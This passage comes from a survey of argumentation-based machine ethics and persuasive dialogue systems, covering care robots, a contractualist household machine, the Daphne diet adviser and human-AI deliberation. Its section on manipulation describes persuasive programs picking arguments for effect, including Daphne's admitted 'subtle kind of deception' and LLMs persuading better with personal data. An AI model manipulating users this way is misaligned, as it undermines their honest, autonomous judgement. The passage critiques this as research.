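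The experiments show that the algorithm can recover weights from cases generated by the same kind of model, but not that people's moral judgements fit that model. The algorithm is robust to random errors, which tend to cancel out. If the people who judged the cases shared a prejudice, their errors would not cancel out, and the algorithm would learn them as weights. GenEth, an older system by Anderson and Anderson, cannot work directly with inconsistent judgements, but it produces a general principle that a critic can read and dispute more easily than a list of fifty weights.

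Adding up reasons also risks the double counting that Walton and Gordon wanted to avoid. For example, if your niece would enjoy the cake mainly because she is hungry, the graph counts her hunger twice.

### Weights on facts but not on principles

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) want to avoid ranking moral principles in advance. They use assumption-based argumentation, a form of structured argumentation in which all the rules are strict and only the assumptions are open to doubt. One argument attacks another by proving the contrary of one of its assumptions. In their system, the assumptions are ethical principles, and only statements of fact receive weights.

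Their example is a care robot that brings a seriously ill patient her medicine, which she refuses to take. The assumptions are that the robot should respect her autonomy and act for her good. Acting for her good supports giving the medicine because her health is at risk, while respecting her autonomy supports withholding it because she has refused. Giving it against her will violates autonomy, and withholding it when she is at risk violates the duty to do good. Without weights, the program finds two extensions, one for each principle, and leaves the choice open. If the patient did not refuse, it would find a single extension in which the robot gives the medicine and satisfies both principles.

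Baldi and colleagues then rate the facts on a scale from 0 to 10, giving the risk of physical harm a 7 and the strength of the refusal a 9. An argument is only as strong as its weakest fact, so the argument for giving the medicine has a strength of 7 and the argument against has a strength of 9. The user can also set an inconsistency budget, which lets the program ignore attacks up to a chosen weight. Both attacks between the principles depend on both facts, so each weighs 7. With a budget of 7, the program can ignore both attacks and accept both principles, but it then supports both giving the medicine and not giving it. Baldi and colleagues conclude that not giving it is slightly preferable because the argument against is stronger.

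The attacks are equally strong in both directions, so they do not affect this recommendation, which comes from comparing the strength of a refusal with the size of a risk. This comparison brings back a weighting of principles, because it assumes that one point of reluctance matters as much as one point of danger. If the designer had used a danger scale that gave more points to a risk of death, the recommendation could have been the opposite.

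The numbers are also uncertain. A separate program is supposed to estimate the risk from ratings of the patient's condition. Baldi and colleagues mention that a patient with the same physical and mental ratings would get a risk of 95 per cent, but they assume 70 per cent in the worked case. With the higher figure, the recommendation would be to give the medicine. The patient's reduced mental capacity also helps to determine the estimate of risk but does not weaken her refusal. In medical ethics, diminished capacity is one of the main grounds for questioning whether a refusal should be final, but the rules provide no way to raise that question.

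Baldi and colleagues have implemented the system and published the code, but they demonstrate it on this scenario, without a trial with patients or clinicians. They intend it to set out a conflict for a human operator, who can override its suggestion. The two extensions without numbers may be the more useful output for that purpose, because they show the operator what each choice would sacrifice.

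### The strongest individual objection

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, start from an ethical theory. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action is permissible if people can justify it to one another by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon restricts the reasons that count as grounds for rejection:

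- They must be personal, so a consideration that affects nobody's interests does not count.
- They must be individual, so an objection concerns what a principle does to one person and cannot appeal to total welfare.
- They must be generic, so they appeal to what anyone in that position would have reason to object to, and not to one person's peculiar tastes.

The system needs a list of the people affected, a list of values, and scores for how strongly a fact bears on each value from each person's point of view. A score that reaches a threshold becomes a premise. ASPIC+ rules then lead from each premise to a verdict for or against the action. Undisputed facts serve as further premises and limit people to the objections they are entitled to raise. Each argument normally contains one moral premise and takes its weight from that premise. When two arguments rebut each other, the heavier one defeats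 the lighter, and the grounded semantics determines the verdict.

In the worked example, a household machine knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is now talking to another member of the household, perhaps the smoker's partner, and must decide whether to tell. The threshold is 2, and the scores are as follows:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

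The information belongs to the smoker and would go to someone else, so the smoker has a privacy objection with a weight of 3. Consent would undercut the objection, but the smoker has not consented. Knowing could help the partner make better-informed choices, so there is an argument for telling with a weight of 2. The partner's privacy score is below the threshold. The smoker's autonomy score reaches it but supports no argument, because the autonomy rule covers only the person who would receive the information. Since 3 is more than 2, the machine keeps the secret.

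Suppose two more relatives would also benefit from knowing, each with a score of 2. Under this framework the smoker's objection still wins, because it only has to outweigh each of the others separately. With the same four numbers in the weighted-reasons model, telling would score 6 against 3 and the machine would reveal the secret. The results differ only because the weighted-reasons model adds reasons across people, a choice the designers make before the machine is used.

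Each policy has some implausible results. If reasons add up, enough people with a trivial interest in some gossip can outweigh one person's serious interest in keeping it private. If they never add up, a robot that can save either one person or five others, all with equally strong claims, faces arguments that defeat one another. The grounded semantics then accepts neither course of action, even though one would save four more people than the other.

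*Bounded Morality* (2026) expresses contractualism as a formula instead of an argument graph. The formula totals each person's welfare over time and judges a course of action by the lowest total. It also avoids adding up different people's claims, but it is a different theory. Suppose that one option slightly harms the worst-off person, while the other greatly harms a better-off person. The formula favours the second option, even though the better-off person has the stronger objection. Two formal versions of Scanlon's idea can therefore give different verdicts even if both look faithful to it. *Bounded Morality* also argues that contractualist reasoning suits small groups and high stakes, since it examines a few people's objections in depth, and a household fits that description.

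The formal version also departs from Scanlon's test because its scores express how much a particular person cares about a value, even though the values themselves are generic (anybody can appeal to privacy). An unusually secretive person therefore has a weightier objection than anyone else in the same position, which the requirement of generic reasons was meant to prevent. The partner could also change the result by claiming a score of 4. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate their scores and that the link between an argument's weight and reasonable rejection remains informal. They offer the cigarette case as an illustration and report no tests.

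### What each system takes as given

| | Jiminy advisor | Weighted reasons | Weighted assumptions | Contractualist framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the norms or reasons | Each stakeholder | Experts who draw the graph | Experts who write the rules | Designers, who choose the values and rules |
| What breaks a conflict | Priorities among stakeholders | Weights learned from judged cases | Weights on facts | Scores for each affected person |
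| Do numbers of people count? | No, since one argument can defeat any number of others | Yes, if each person's interest is a separate reason | No, since an argument is as strong as its weakest fact | No, by design |
| Evidence so far | Proofs and worked examples | Experiments on artificial cases | Working code and a worked example | A worked example |

None of these systems includes an argument about whether the number of people affected should count. The contractualist framework openly takes its answer from Scanlon, while in the Jiminy advisor and the system of weighted assumptions the answer is a by-product of the mathematics. In a Dung graph, an argument with ten identical attackers is treated like an argument with one. This is sensible when ten people repeat the same evidence about whether a claim is true, but much less obviously right when the attackers represent ten people who would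 be harmed.

### Where the moral work is done

Changing one input while keeping the others fixed can show how much the argumentation contributes. Reversing one priority in the smart-speaker case turns a duty to report into a duty to keep quiet. A higher estimate of risk reverses the advice about the medicine, and two extra points for the partner would lead to the secret about the cigarette being revealed. In each case, the change affects the point on which people would disagree.

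The experiment with constant weights shows that the graph's structure matters more than one might expect, but this does not support the opposite view, because the structure is itself an input. An expert who records a theft as a reason against giving someone cake, and regret as something that weakens that reason, has made several moral judgements before the arithmetic combines them.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that work on norm-based agents typically starts with norms that the researchers stipulate to be moral or to reflect human values. It is then natural to call an agent's behaviour moral if it complies with those norms. This gives engineers a clear criterion, but no way to discover that the norms are bad. The same limit applies to the system that Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions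 Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, which reasons about uncertain outcomes. The program checks whether each choice would still be defensible in hindsight, given each of its possible outcomes, but someone must first supply the outcomes, their probabilities and utilities, and a list of forbidden states.

Alcaraz and colleagues recommend the model of weighted reasons because most ethical theories fit it. A utilitarian can enter an act's consequences as reasons and their severity as weights, while someone who believes in several basic duties can enter those duties as reasons. This generality is useful to engineers, but it does not settle the moral disagreement, because a formalism that accommodates rival theories equally well gives no grounds for choosing between them.

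The argumentation did contribute to the outcome in the variant of the smart-speaker case, where the program combined norms from two parties into an argument that neither had put forward, and this argument ended the dilemma. Working out what one's commitments imply is part of moral reasoning, and people are often bad at it when they have many commitments. But people may also give up a principle when it leads to a verdict that seems plainly wrong. None of the four systems does this during an argument, although the learning algorithm can adjust its weights if somebody gives it corrected verdicts.

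In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) make such correction central to their design. A component called the Moral Advisor can tell the machine that an act was impermissible, why, and what it should have done instead, and the machine then revises its stock of reasons. The advisor may be a user, a committee of experts or a set of principles from public deliberation. Jahn and colleagues describe it as the ultimate authority on moral questions, so the machine can improve only as far as the advisor's judgement allows.

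Practical adequacy therefore depends partly on who can see and change the inputs. In the Jiminy advisor, the stakeholders' norms are open to public scrutiny, so a user can object to what the manufacturer has entered. The contractualist framework is meant to represent each person's own point of view. However, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in practice designers would usually assign the scores, or the system would infer them from context, so the smoker may never have been asked how much the secret matters.

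## Computational models of rhetoric and speech

Suppose the smoker's partner asks the household machine whether anyone has been smoking. The machine has a winning argument for keeping quiet, but it cannot give that argument as its answer because mentioning the smoker's privacy would reveal the secret. An argument can be a good basis for a decision and still be the wrong thing to say, and a graph of attacks does not represent this difference. Some researchers therefore want to combine formal argument with a second model that represents who is speaking, to whom and in what words.

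In *Computational Models of Rhetorical Argument* (2003), Crosswhite, Fox and colleagues say they think that programmers can formalise theories of rhetoric by extending them while staying true to their spirit, and that both artificial intelligence and the study of rhetoric would benefit. Grasso is more cautious in *Towards Computational Rhetoric* (2002), using logical notation to define rhetorical concepts precisely but warning that a logical approach to rhetoric would miss the point of a rhetorical argument, which depends on how the audience sees the world and aims at a judgement of value more than at truth or falsity. In Grasso's account, such an argument works largely by transferring value from one thing to another. For example, someone who wants to be slim and hears that eating fruit helps may come to value fruit more.

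### Perelman's techniques in a diet adviser

Grasso, Cawsey and Jones (2000), in *Dialectical argumentation to solve conflicts in advice giving*, built these ideas into Daphne, a program that tries to persuade people to eat more healthily. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca had collected techniques that people use successfully in ordinary argument. Grasso and her co-workers sort them into four groups:

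| Technique | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-logical | The argument resembles a proof | You buy only cheap things, and apples are cheap, so you should buy apples |
| Based on the structure of reality | It uses a link that the audience already accepts, such as cause and effect | Eating fruit helps you slim |
| Establishing the structure of reality | It creates a new link from an example or a model | Healthy people have fruit for breakfast |
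| Dissociation | It splits a concept that the audience had treated as one | People who watch their diet are responsible, not self-centred |

Daphne represents each technique as one or more schemas. Each schema has a goal, conditions that must hold before Daphne uses it, and steps for carrying it out. To check the conditions, Daphne keeps a record of what the user seems to believe and value. It records things as good or bad from a particular perspective, such as health or social life, rather than simply good or bad. A user may even think that eating fruit is good for their social life, because it improves their self-image, and bad for it, because nobody eats fruit in a pub. Daphne stores both judgements without treating them as a contradiction.

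In the worked example, the program, Daphne, asks whether the user has considered eating more fruit, and the user says no. Daphne then searches for an argument from consequences. The schema requires an outcome that the user regards as bad and that, according to the program's beliefs, fruit helps prevent. Cancer meets both conditions, so Daphne replies that fruit is good for health because it helps prevent cancer.

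The user answers that fruit is boring and "granny's stuff". Daphne infers that the user sees eating fruit as bad from an emotional perspective, ranks that perspective above health (having answered a point about health with one about boredom), and does not want to be like a grandmother. The program then tries dissociation, conceding that pears may be boring but saying that avocados are different. It cannot assume that the user finds avocados exciting, so it adds that they are the favourite of Californians, whom the user might want to resemble.

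In the same exchange, a value-based framework would only determine that the objection from boredom defeats the argument from health for an audience that ranks enjoyment above health. Daphne instead uses the objection as information about the listener and searches for a better reply. That reply may still be a poor argument, because even if Californians do like avocados, that hardly bears on whether this user should eat more fruit.

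Grasso and colleagues tested the approach by email with 46 people, who were told in the invitation that a person would simulate the system. They exchanged more than 500 messages with this person, who translated their messages into logic and Daphne's output into English. Among those questioned afterwards, 81 per cent had enjoyed taking part and 55 per cent said that the exchange had made them consider changing their habits. But 42 per cent found some messages irritating. Many complained that they were too imperious and knowing, and some felt that the adviser did not listen to them. The participants came from a mailing list about nutrition, there was no comparison group, and nobody measured what they ate. The trial therefore indicates that people will tolerate this style of advice, at least when a person relays it, but provides little evidence about whether Perelman's techniques change behaviour.

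### Reasonable and effective at once

Daphne chooses its arguments for their effect. Pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop in Amsterdam in the 1970s, adds a standard for judging such choices. *Building Bridges Between Everyday Argument and Formal Representations of Reasoning* (Dębowska, Łoziński and Reed, 2009) describes its central element as an ideal model of a critical discussion, in which a protagonist defends a standpoint and an antagonist tests it. They do this through speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, challenging or conceding. As in the dialogue systems that Prakken describes, each speaker acquires commitments that the other can use.

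The model is a guide for people who want to resolve a disagreement and a template for judging real discussions. A dispute may concern whether a speech act is proper as well as whether a proposition is true, so a move can be at fault even if it contains no faulty inference. If Hal threatened Carla to stop her from raising an objection, he would break the rules of a critical discussion without making a bad argument.

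Real speakers want to win as well as argue reasonably. Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser called the attempt to do both strategic manoeuvring, which van Eemeren's chapter in *Rhetoric and argumentation in the beginning of the XXIst century* (2009) places between rhetorical effectiveness and dialectical reasonableness. Speakers manoeuvre when they choose which point to raise, adapt it to the listener and decide how to word it. Hal might begin with his promise to replace the insulin, remind Carla that she would have done the same for him, and say that he "borrowed" it. This is legitimate if he can replace the insulin, but if he has no money and no prospect of any, "borrowed" misleads her and the manoeuvre becomes a fallacy.

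Dębowska and colleagues link strategic manoeuvring to the strategies of programs in the Arguing Agents Competition. The link is natural because a strategy picks one of the moves that a dialogue protocol allows. But following the protocol is only a small part of being reasonable. A typical protocol would let Hal say "borrowed" because it checks the type of move, not whether the word is fair.

### Tying inferences to speech acts

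Assessing how people argue requires first finding the arguments in what they say. Katarzyna Budzynska and Chris Reed developed Inference Anchoring Theory for this purpose. An analyst records the utterances and the statements they express, then marks which speech act connects each utterance to its statement. The theory is distinctive in assigning some speech acts to the step from one utterance to the next rather than to either utterance alone.

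Suppose Carla asks Hal, "Why was it all right to take my insulin?", and he answers, "I would have died without it." The analysis runs as follows:

| Part of the exchange | Speech act | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's question | Challenging | It was all right for Hal to take Carla's insulin |
| Hal's answer | Asserting | Hal would have died without Carla's insulin |
| The step from her question to his answer | Arguing | The second statement supports the first |

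*Theoretical foundations for illocutionary structure parsing* explains the last row using the example of someone who enters the room just in time to hear the answer. This person can tell that Hal has asserted something, but not that he has argued for anything, because only Carla's question makes his statement a reason. A program can therefore use the order of moves as a clue to argument structure that is missing from the words of the answer.

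The theory also covers questions that put forward claims. In an episode of *Moral Maze*, a BBC radio programme, Lawrence James called British conduct in Kenya in the 1950s a "ghastly aberration". Clifford Longley asked whether it was in fact typical, and whether it was the product of an unsustainable policy. Longley was putting forward a claim and a reason for it, but he could still retreat by saying that he had only asked. Unlike someone asking an ordinary rhetorical question, he was also inviting James to agree or disagree. An analyst labels both questions as assertive questioning, which preserves both the opinion and the caution with which Longley expressed it, whereas a Dung graph would contain only the opinion.

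The Centre for Argument Technology's *A Quick Start Guide to Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT)* (2023) reports that analysts have applied the method to more than 3.5 million words in fifteen languages. They classify conflicts as rebutting, undermining or undercutting, so a program could pass the resulting inferences and conflicts to a formal semantics. But the guide tells analysts to record the arguments that speakers intended, good or bad, and to add as little as possible. Hal's unstated principle, that people may take another's property to save their own lives, does not appear in the table. Carla would probably want to discuss that principle, and someone would have to supply it before ASPIC+ could represent Hal's argument.

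The theory also covers the speaker's character. Budzynska argues that people cannot vouch for their own credibility, because the assertion "I am credible" mentions one of the conditions for its own success. *Inferences and illocutions*, a critical discussion of the theory, accepts that this is a kind of circularity but treats it as less of a problem than Budzynska does.

Piwek, Amidei and Stoyanchev (2025), in *Coherence of Argumentative Dialogue Snippets*, tested whether the structures that analysts mark make a difference to readers. They took short exchanges from *Moral Maze* and replaced the content with claims about Brexit, veganism or vaccination from an online debating site. Some versions kept the original pattern of support and conflict, while others had a random one. Some also phrased questions as questions, while others turned nearly everything into plain statements. In all, 87 people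 rated 933 exchanges for coherence on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Mean coherence |
|---|---|
| Original relations, plain statements | 5.99 |
| Original relations, original types of speech act | 5.88 |
| Random relations, plain statements | 4.66 |
| Random relations, original types of speech act | 4.46 |
| Unaltered radio exchanges | 4.90 |

The inferential relations clearly mattered, but Piwek and colleagues found no benefit from expressing the speech acts. This is awkward for the view that a model of argument needs a model of how people say things, but it does not refute it. Readers can often tell from context that a plain statement raises a question, and the plain versions still contained stock challenges such as "Why?". The raters also judged only whether the exchanges were coherent. Longley's choice of a question over an assertion may affect what he has to defend even if it does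 not improve coherence.

### Which moral appeals people make

Annotated debates also let researchers study moral argument in bulk. Moral argument analytics, which researchers introduced in 2024, combines Inference Anchoring Theory with moral foundations theory. In moral foundations theory, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that moral judgements draw on a few basic intuitions, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. A program searches for words associated with each intuition and labels the arguments that contain them with that intuition.

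The developers applied it to five collections totalling about 240,000 words and 9,000 arguments: British parliamentary debates from 1979 to 1990, episodes of *Moral Maze*, televised debates from the 2016 American presidential campaign, Reddit reactions to those debates, and Reddit threads about conspiracy theories on COVID-19 vaccination. They reported an average accuracy of 78 per cent for the argument annotation and 83 per cent for the moral labels. The second figure is inflated because most moral categories are absent from any given passage, and each correctly reported absence counts towards accuracy. On a measure that reflects both missed and false detections, the program's average score across the categories was 0.63 out of 1.

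Across the collections, supporting arguments often appealed to loyalty and authority, while attacking arguments appealed more to care. The pattern for care held in *Moral Maze* and both Reddit collections, but not in Parliament or the presidential debates. In the presidential debates, loyalty appeared in about 40 per cent of supporting moral arguments and 30 per cent of attacking ones, but authority was about twice as common in attack, at 53 per cent compared with 27. Vices such as harm and degradation featured in 49 per cent of moral arguments online and 26 per cent offline.

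These figures, produced with the formalists' own tools, support the sceptics' claim that moral argument varies with its context. The developers also conclude that some foundations persuade better in certain contexts, but their data record which appeals speakers made, not whether listeners changed their views. A word list is also imprecise. If it counts "nation" as a sign of loyalty, it will label almost any speech by a presidential candidate as an appeal to loyalty. On *Moral Maze*, a programme about moral dilemmas, 54 per cent of the arguments received no moral label. Either much moral argument concerns ordinary facts, as the dispute about Carla's money does, or the list misses much of the moral content.

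### Systems that model the listener

Other researchers have measured persuasion directly. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) studied conversations meant to change behaviour, for example by persuading people to exercise. Such a chatbot needs information about why people don't exercise, so the researchers developed ways to collect arguments on both sides, with information about when each is useful. In studies with participants, a chatbot that used this information was more persuasive.

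Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, represent the listener by how strongly they believe each argument and what they are concerned about. A listener can believe an argument that doesn't address their concerns. A busy parent, for example, may fully believe that exercise prevents heart disease and still not exercise for lack of time, so an argument about ten-minute workouts is better than another statistic about heart disease. The system chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many ways the conversation could continue and favours the moves that lead to the best results. In a study with human participants, it did better than a baseline system that ignored beliefs and concerns.

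The survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) describes one chatbot that let users reply only by choosing from a list, and another that learned to recognise people's most common concerns. The second chatbot picked counterarguments to match those concerns, which worked better than picking at random. Its developers later built a similar chatbot around a small argument graph, which suggests that this kind of persuasion does not require a large store of data.

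An audience in Bench-Capon's frameworks also has its own priorities, but the program computes which arguments that audience should accept, whereas Hadoux and colleagues' system looks for whatever is most likely to persuade the listener. Their experiment shows that modeling the listener makes a program more persuasive, but it could not show that the people persuaded ended up with better reasons for their beliefs.

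### The charge of manipulation

A speaker who picks arguments for their effect may give reasons he does not hold. The program Daphne can tell a user that fruit matters because it helps with slimming, even when slimming is important only to the user. Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that this is "a subtle kind of deception". The problem is worse in a moral argument, since people usually take a moral reason as a sign of what the speaker values. If a machine urges Carla to forgive Hal out of loyalty to a friend, but would have urged a different woman to forgive him out of respect for the law, Carla has reason to feel manipulated.

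One defence of tailoring arguments to an audience is that every serious arguer does it. Perelman held that speakers must start from what their audience accepts, and people who ignore their listeners' concerns seem more arrogant than honest. When Grasso and colleagues asked five nutritionists to advise fictitious users by email, the nutritionists stressed to users who said they had no time that grilling is quick, and said less about its health benefits. Nobody would call that manipulation, because grilling is quick and its speed is a real reason for a busy person to do it. The defence does not cover the argument about Californians and their avocados, which works, if at all, by making fruit seem glamorous.

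Designers can also restrict what a program may say. Daphne may be insincere about its own beliefs, but not about what it takes the user to believe. This safeguard is limited because the program's own beliefs include its knowledge of nutrition. The conditions on particular schemas are a stronger safeguard, since the program can use the argument from consequences only if it believes that the food has the effect. Grasso describes an earlier system by Zukerman, Korb and McConachy that had a setting for fairness. At "orthodox" the program used only sound forms of inference. At "licentious", which an advertiser would have reason to choose, it could do anything that made the argument more effective.

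Under pragma-dialectics, speakers may adapt to the listener as much as they like, provided they keep to the rules of a critical discussion. These rules exclude threats and misleading words but are less effective against selective presentation. A system that has ten considerations available, and mentions only the three that will persuade this listener, may break no rule in any single move. A stricter test is whether the argument would still persuade the listener if they knew why the system had chosen it. The advice about grilling passes this test, and so would an honest appeal to Carla's friendship with Hal.

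These worries had little practical importance while persuasive programs relied on small graphs and menus of replies, which language models do not need. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or with another person. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had a success rate of 64.4 per cent, and its odds of persuading were 81.2 per cent higher than those of a human debater without such information. Both the debater and the available information differ in that comparison, so by itself it does not show how much the tailoring added.

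Other evidence suggests that tailoring is not always what matters most. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on models that adapt covertly to a listener's bodily signals, notes that messages fitted to people's personality or values can beat generic ones, but large studies have found little benefit over a strong generic prompt. It also cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, without consistently changing how much they gave. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals across levels of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* also summarises a political study with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues, which emphasises a model's later training and its prompt.

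If tailoring adds little, the objection to listener models in particular is weaker. The broader worry remains, because a generic message that influences almost everyone could do more harm than one fitted to a single person, and its listeners would have no sign that anyone had targeted them. Researchers also have limited means of judging which cases count as manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compares existing collections of manipulative and persuasive texts, and many of them include neither a moral assessment of the influence nor a check on whether it affected what people did.

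A practical advantage of explicit models of argument is that an inspector can check why the system chose an argument. Daphne stores its assumptions about the user, the schemas it has used and the conditions each had to meet, so an inspector could see that it mentioned slimming because the user cares about slimming. A language model keeps no such record of the considerations it left out. When asked, it can give a plausible explanation for its choice of argument, but that explanation may not match the process that led to the choice.

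## Moral dialogue between people and machines

The diet adviser Daphne adapts its arguments to what the user says, but it always recommends fruit. In a discussion between people, a good reply can also change the first speaker's conclusion. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that being open to such change is what a moral machine needs most. They judge adequacy by the exchange between machines and people, not by a model that a machine runs alone. On this view, a formal model can leave out much of moral argument and still be adequate if it lets people add what is missing.

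### Justification alone and with others

Habermas made the philosophical case for this view in the essay *Discourse Ethics* (1983). One person can apply some well-known moral tests alone. Kant's test is whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. John Rawls's is which principles you would choose for a society if you did not know your place in it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend their impartial ordering in a similar way, and Hal can apply it without speaking to Carla.

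Habermas holds that such solitary reasoning cannot justify a norm. A norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept the foreseeable consequences of people generally following it, and they must actually discuss it to find out whether they could. People who take part can correct others who misdescribe their interests. Hal may suppose that Carla would mind only the cost of the insulin, when she is more upset that someone entered her house. Others can also question how people describe their own interests. If Carla says that she could never feel safe at home again, Hal can ask whether that is true.

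Hal cannot hold this discussion before he acts, since Carla is out and he has little time. Infants and future generations can never take part in one. In such cases someone has to imagine what the absent people would say, which is solitary reasoning again. But people can discuss the norms for emergencies before a machine has to apply them, and they can ask the machine to justify its actions afterwards. A formal model could help in both discussions if the people affected can use it.

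### Joint reasoning about values

In *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, Modgil proposes that people and machines use formal dialogue to reason about values together. The proposal rests partly on a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that reasoning evolved for communication. Giving reasons helps speakers to be believed, and examining those reasons and looking for counterarguments helps listeners avoid being misled. People reasoning alone therefore tend to collect support for what they already believe. This habit does less harm in a group whose members all want the right answer, because others criticize each person's one-sided case.

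Modgil also doubts some AI researchers' suggestion that machines can learn values just by observing and questioning people. That approach assumes that people know the answers, but they often behave badly, and they are unsure about questions that new technology raises. Suppose a machine whose task is to maximise happiness finds that outward circumstances have little lasting effect on how happy people feel, and draws them into increasingly virtual lives. People's past choices may not show whether this would be wrong. Modgil proposes that people and machines deliberate together about such questions, much as a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock did about embryo research. The machine would contribute information and a longer view of the consequences, and people would contribute their values.

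The psychological evidence may not carry over to this setting. It concerns people arguing with other people, and the benefit depends on the speakers having different views and the listeners being wary. A machine that always agreed with its user would only give the user more reasons for views they already held. A user who trusted the machine too much would stop checking what it said. Modgil's position paper reports no experiment on either danger.

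Rules of dialogue could reduce the first danger by requiring both sides to answer challenges. In the dialogues that Modgil describes, every move after the first replies to an earlier one, so the conversation forms a tree. A counterargument attacks the move it answers, and so does the question "why?". Moves count as winning or losing by the same rule that labels arguments *in* or *out*, so a claim loses when someone asks for a reason and wins again once the speaker gives one. If the speakers make every argument that the rules and the statements so far allow, the result agrees with a Dung semantics applied to those statements.

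*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives a practical reason for defining the types of move exactly. Suppose you want to avoid a visitor, and your software assistant asks the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. If the assistants communicate in ordinary language, the host's assistant might ask the visitor on your behalf. A formal message can limit the request to information the host's assistant already has.

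### Inquiry instead of persuasion

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil apply the proposal to language models in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024). They argue that most formal work has focused on persuasion, in which one side wins and the other loses. In an inquiry, the speakers are all trying to find the best answer, so they may build a single argument together and may attack their own arguments.

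Their main example is a conversation about abortion. A woman proposes banning it because it ends a life early. The program replies "So?", and she adds that all humans have a right to life. The program's question thus brings out the kind of unstated principle that was missing from the analysis of Hal's answer to Carla. The program then asks about a woman's right to choose. When she answers that the right to life takes precedence, the program asks why, and her proposal lacks support until she can justify that priority. If neither side can settle which right comes first, they can turn to the consequences of a ban.

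The program could also ask whether she supports the death penalty. If she does, it can point out the contradiction, and she might restrict the right to life to people who have not killed anyone. A Dung graph containing only her original principle would not produce this revision by itself. The exchange gives her a reason to make it, although she could equally well give up her support for the death penalty.

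Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues intend the program to explore the question without persuading the user. Yet every challenge in their example counts against the woman's position, and the studies the program finally offers report a benefit of giving women the choice. A user who began with the opposite view would presumably face the opposite challenges, but someone who saw only this conversation could not tell the program from one designed to persuade.

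The example is a sketch of what a future system should do. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found in preliminary work that language models could match arguments to schemes but confused similar ones and had difficulty identifying which critical question an argument answers. Designers may also need new schemes. Modgil reports that Walton's schemes were often too general for a system that helped clinicians discuss organ transplants, so its developers wrote more specific ones about the safety of medical actions.

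### Dialogues that choose a moral theory

*Dialogues on moral theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) models a society that chooses its own norms. A "moral theory" here is a set of rules with an order of priority among them. The dialogue starts from one theory. In each round the agents propose alternatives, and a fixed selection rule determines which alternative becomes the new starting point. The dialogue ends when no agent has another alternative to propose.

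Each theory has a score for each agent. One way to calculate the scores is to build arguments from the theory's rules in the style of ASPIC+, find the justified ones under the grounded semantics, and add up what the rules in those arguments are worth to each agent. In the main example, three people discuss taxation, and the scores are given in advance:

| Theory | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
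|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, severe punishment for evasion | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, shorter prison terms for tax fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| An amnesty for tax evaders | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

A utilitarian selection rule selects severe punishment, which has the highest total. The maximin rule, which Governatori and colleagues take from Rawls, selects the theory under which the worst-off person scores highest. This is shorter prison terms, under which nobody scores below 2. A third rule selects a theory that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Governatori and colleagues say that this rule yields the amnesty, but by their own definition all three proposals are Pareto optimal. The amnesty stands out only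 because it alone harms nobody compared with the current rules.

They also state that if the current theory remains an option in every round, the last theory chosen will be optimal among all those proposed. This is true of the utilitarian and maximin rules but not of the Pareto rule. Suppose the group starts with scores of 2, 2 and 2, moves to 3, 3 and 1, and then moves to 1, 1 and 2. Each choice is Pareto optimal among the options in its round, yet two people end up worse off than at the start and nobody is better off.

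The larger problem is that the agents can propose theories but cannot question a score. The high earner and the low earner might object that what the evader gains from breaking the law should not count, but the model gives them no way to say so. The model also treats impartiality as a random draw among the proposals, whereas Rawls's choosers have reasons for the principles they select. By Habermas's standard, this is still close to solitary calculation, with several people supplying the inputs. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, see a related weakness in the Jiminy advisor, whose stakeholders do not control how it uses their norms. They plan a version in which software representatives argue on the stakeholders' behalf.

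### A language model with a formal evaluator

In most of the systems described so far, people had to write the arguments or the rules that generate them. A language model can write arguments about almost anything, and a formal semantics can then evaluate them. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, combine the two in a system that judges whether a claim is true:

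1. The language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. It may then do the same for each of those arguments.
2. The model gives each argument a base strength between 0 and 1. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. A gradual semantics calculates how far the arguments raise or lower the strength of the claim.
4. The system accepts the claim if its final strength is above 0.5.

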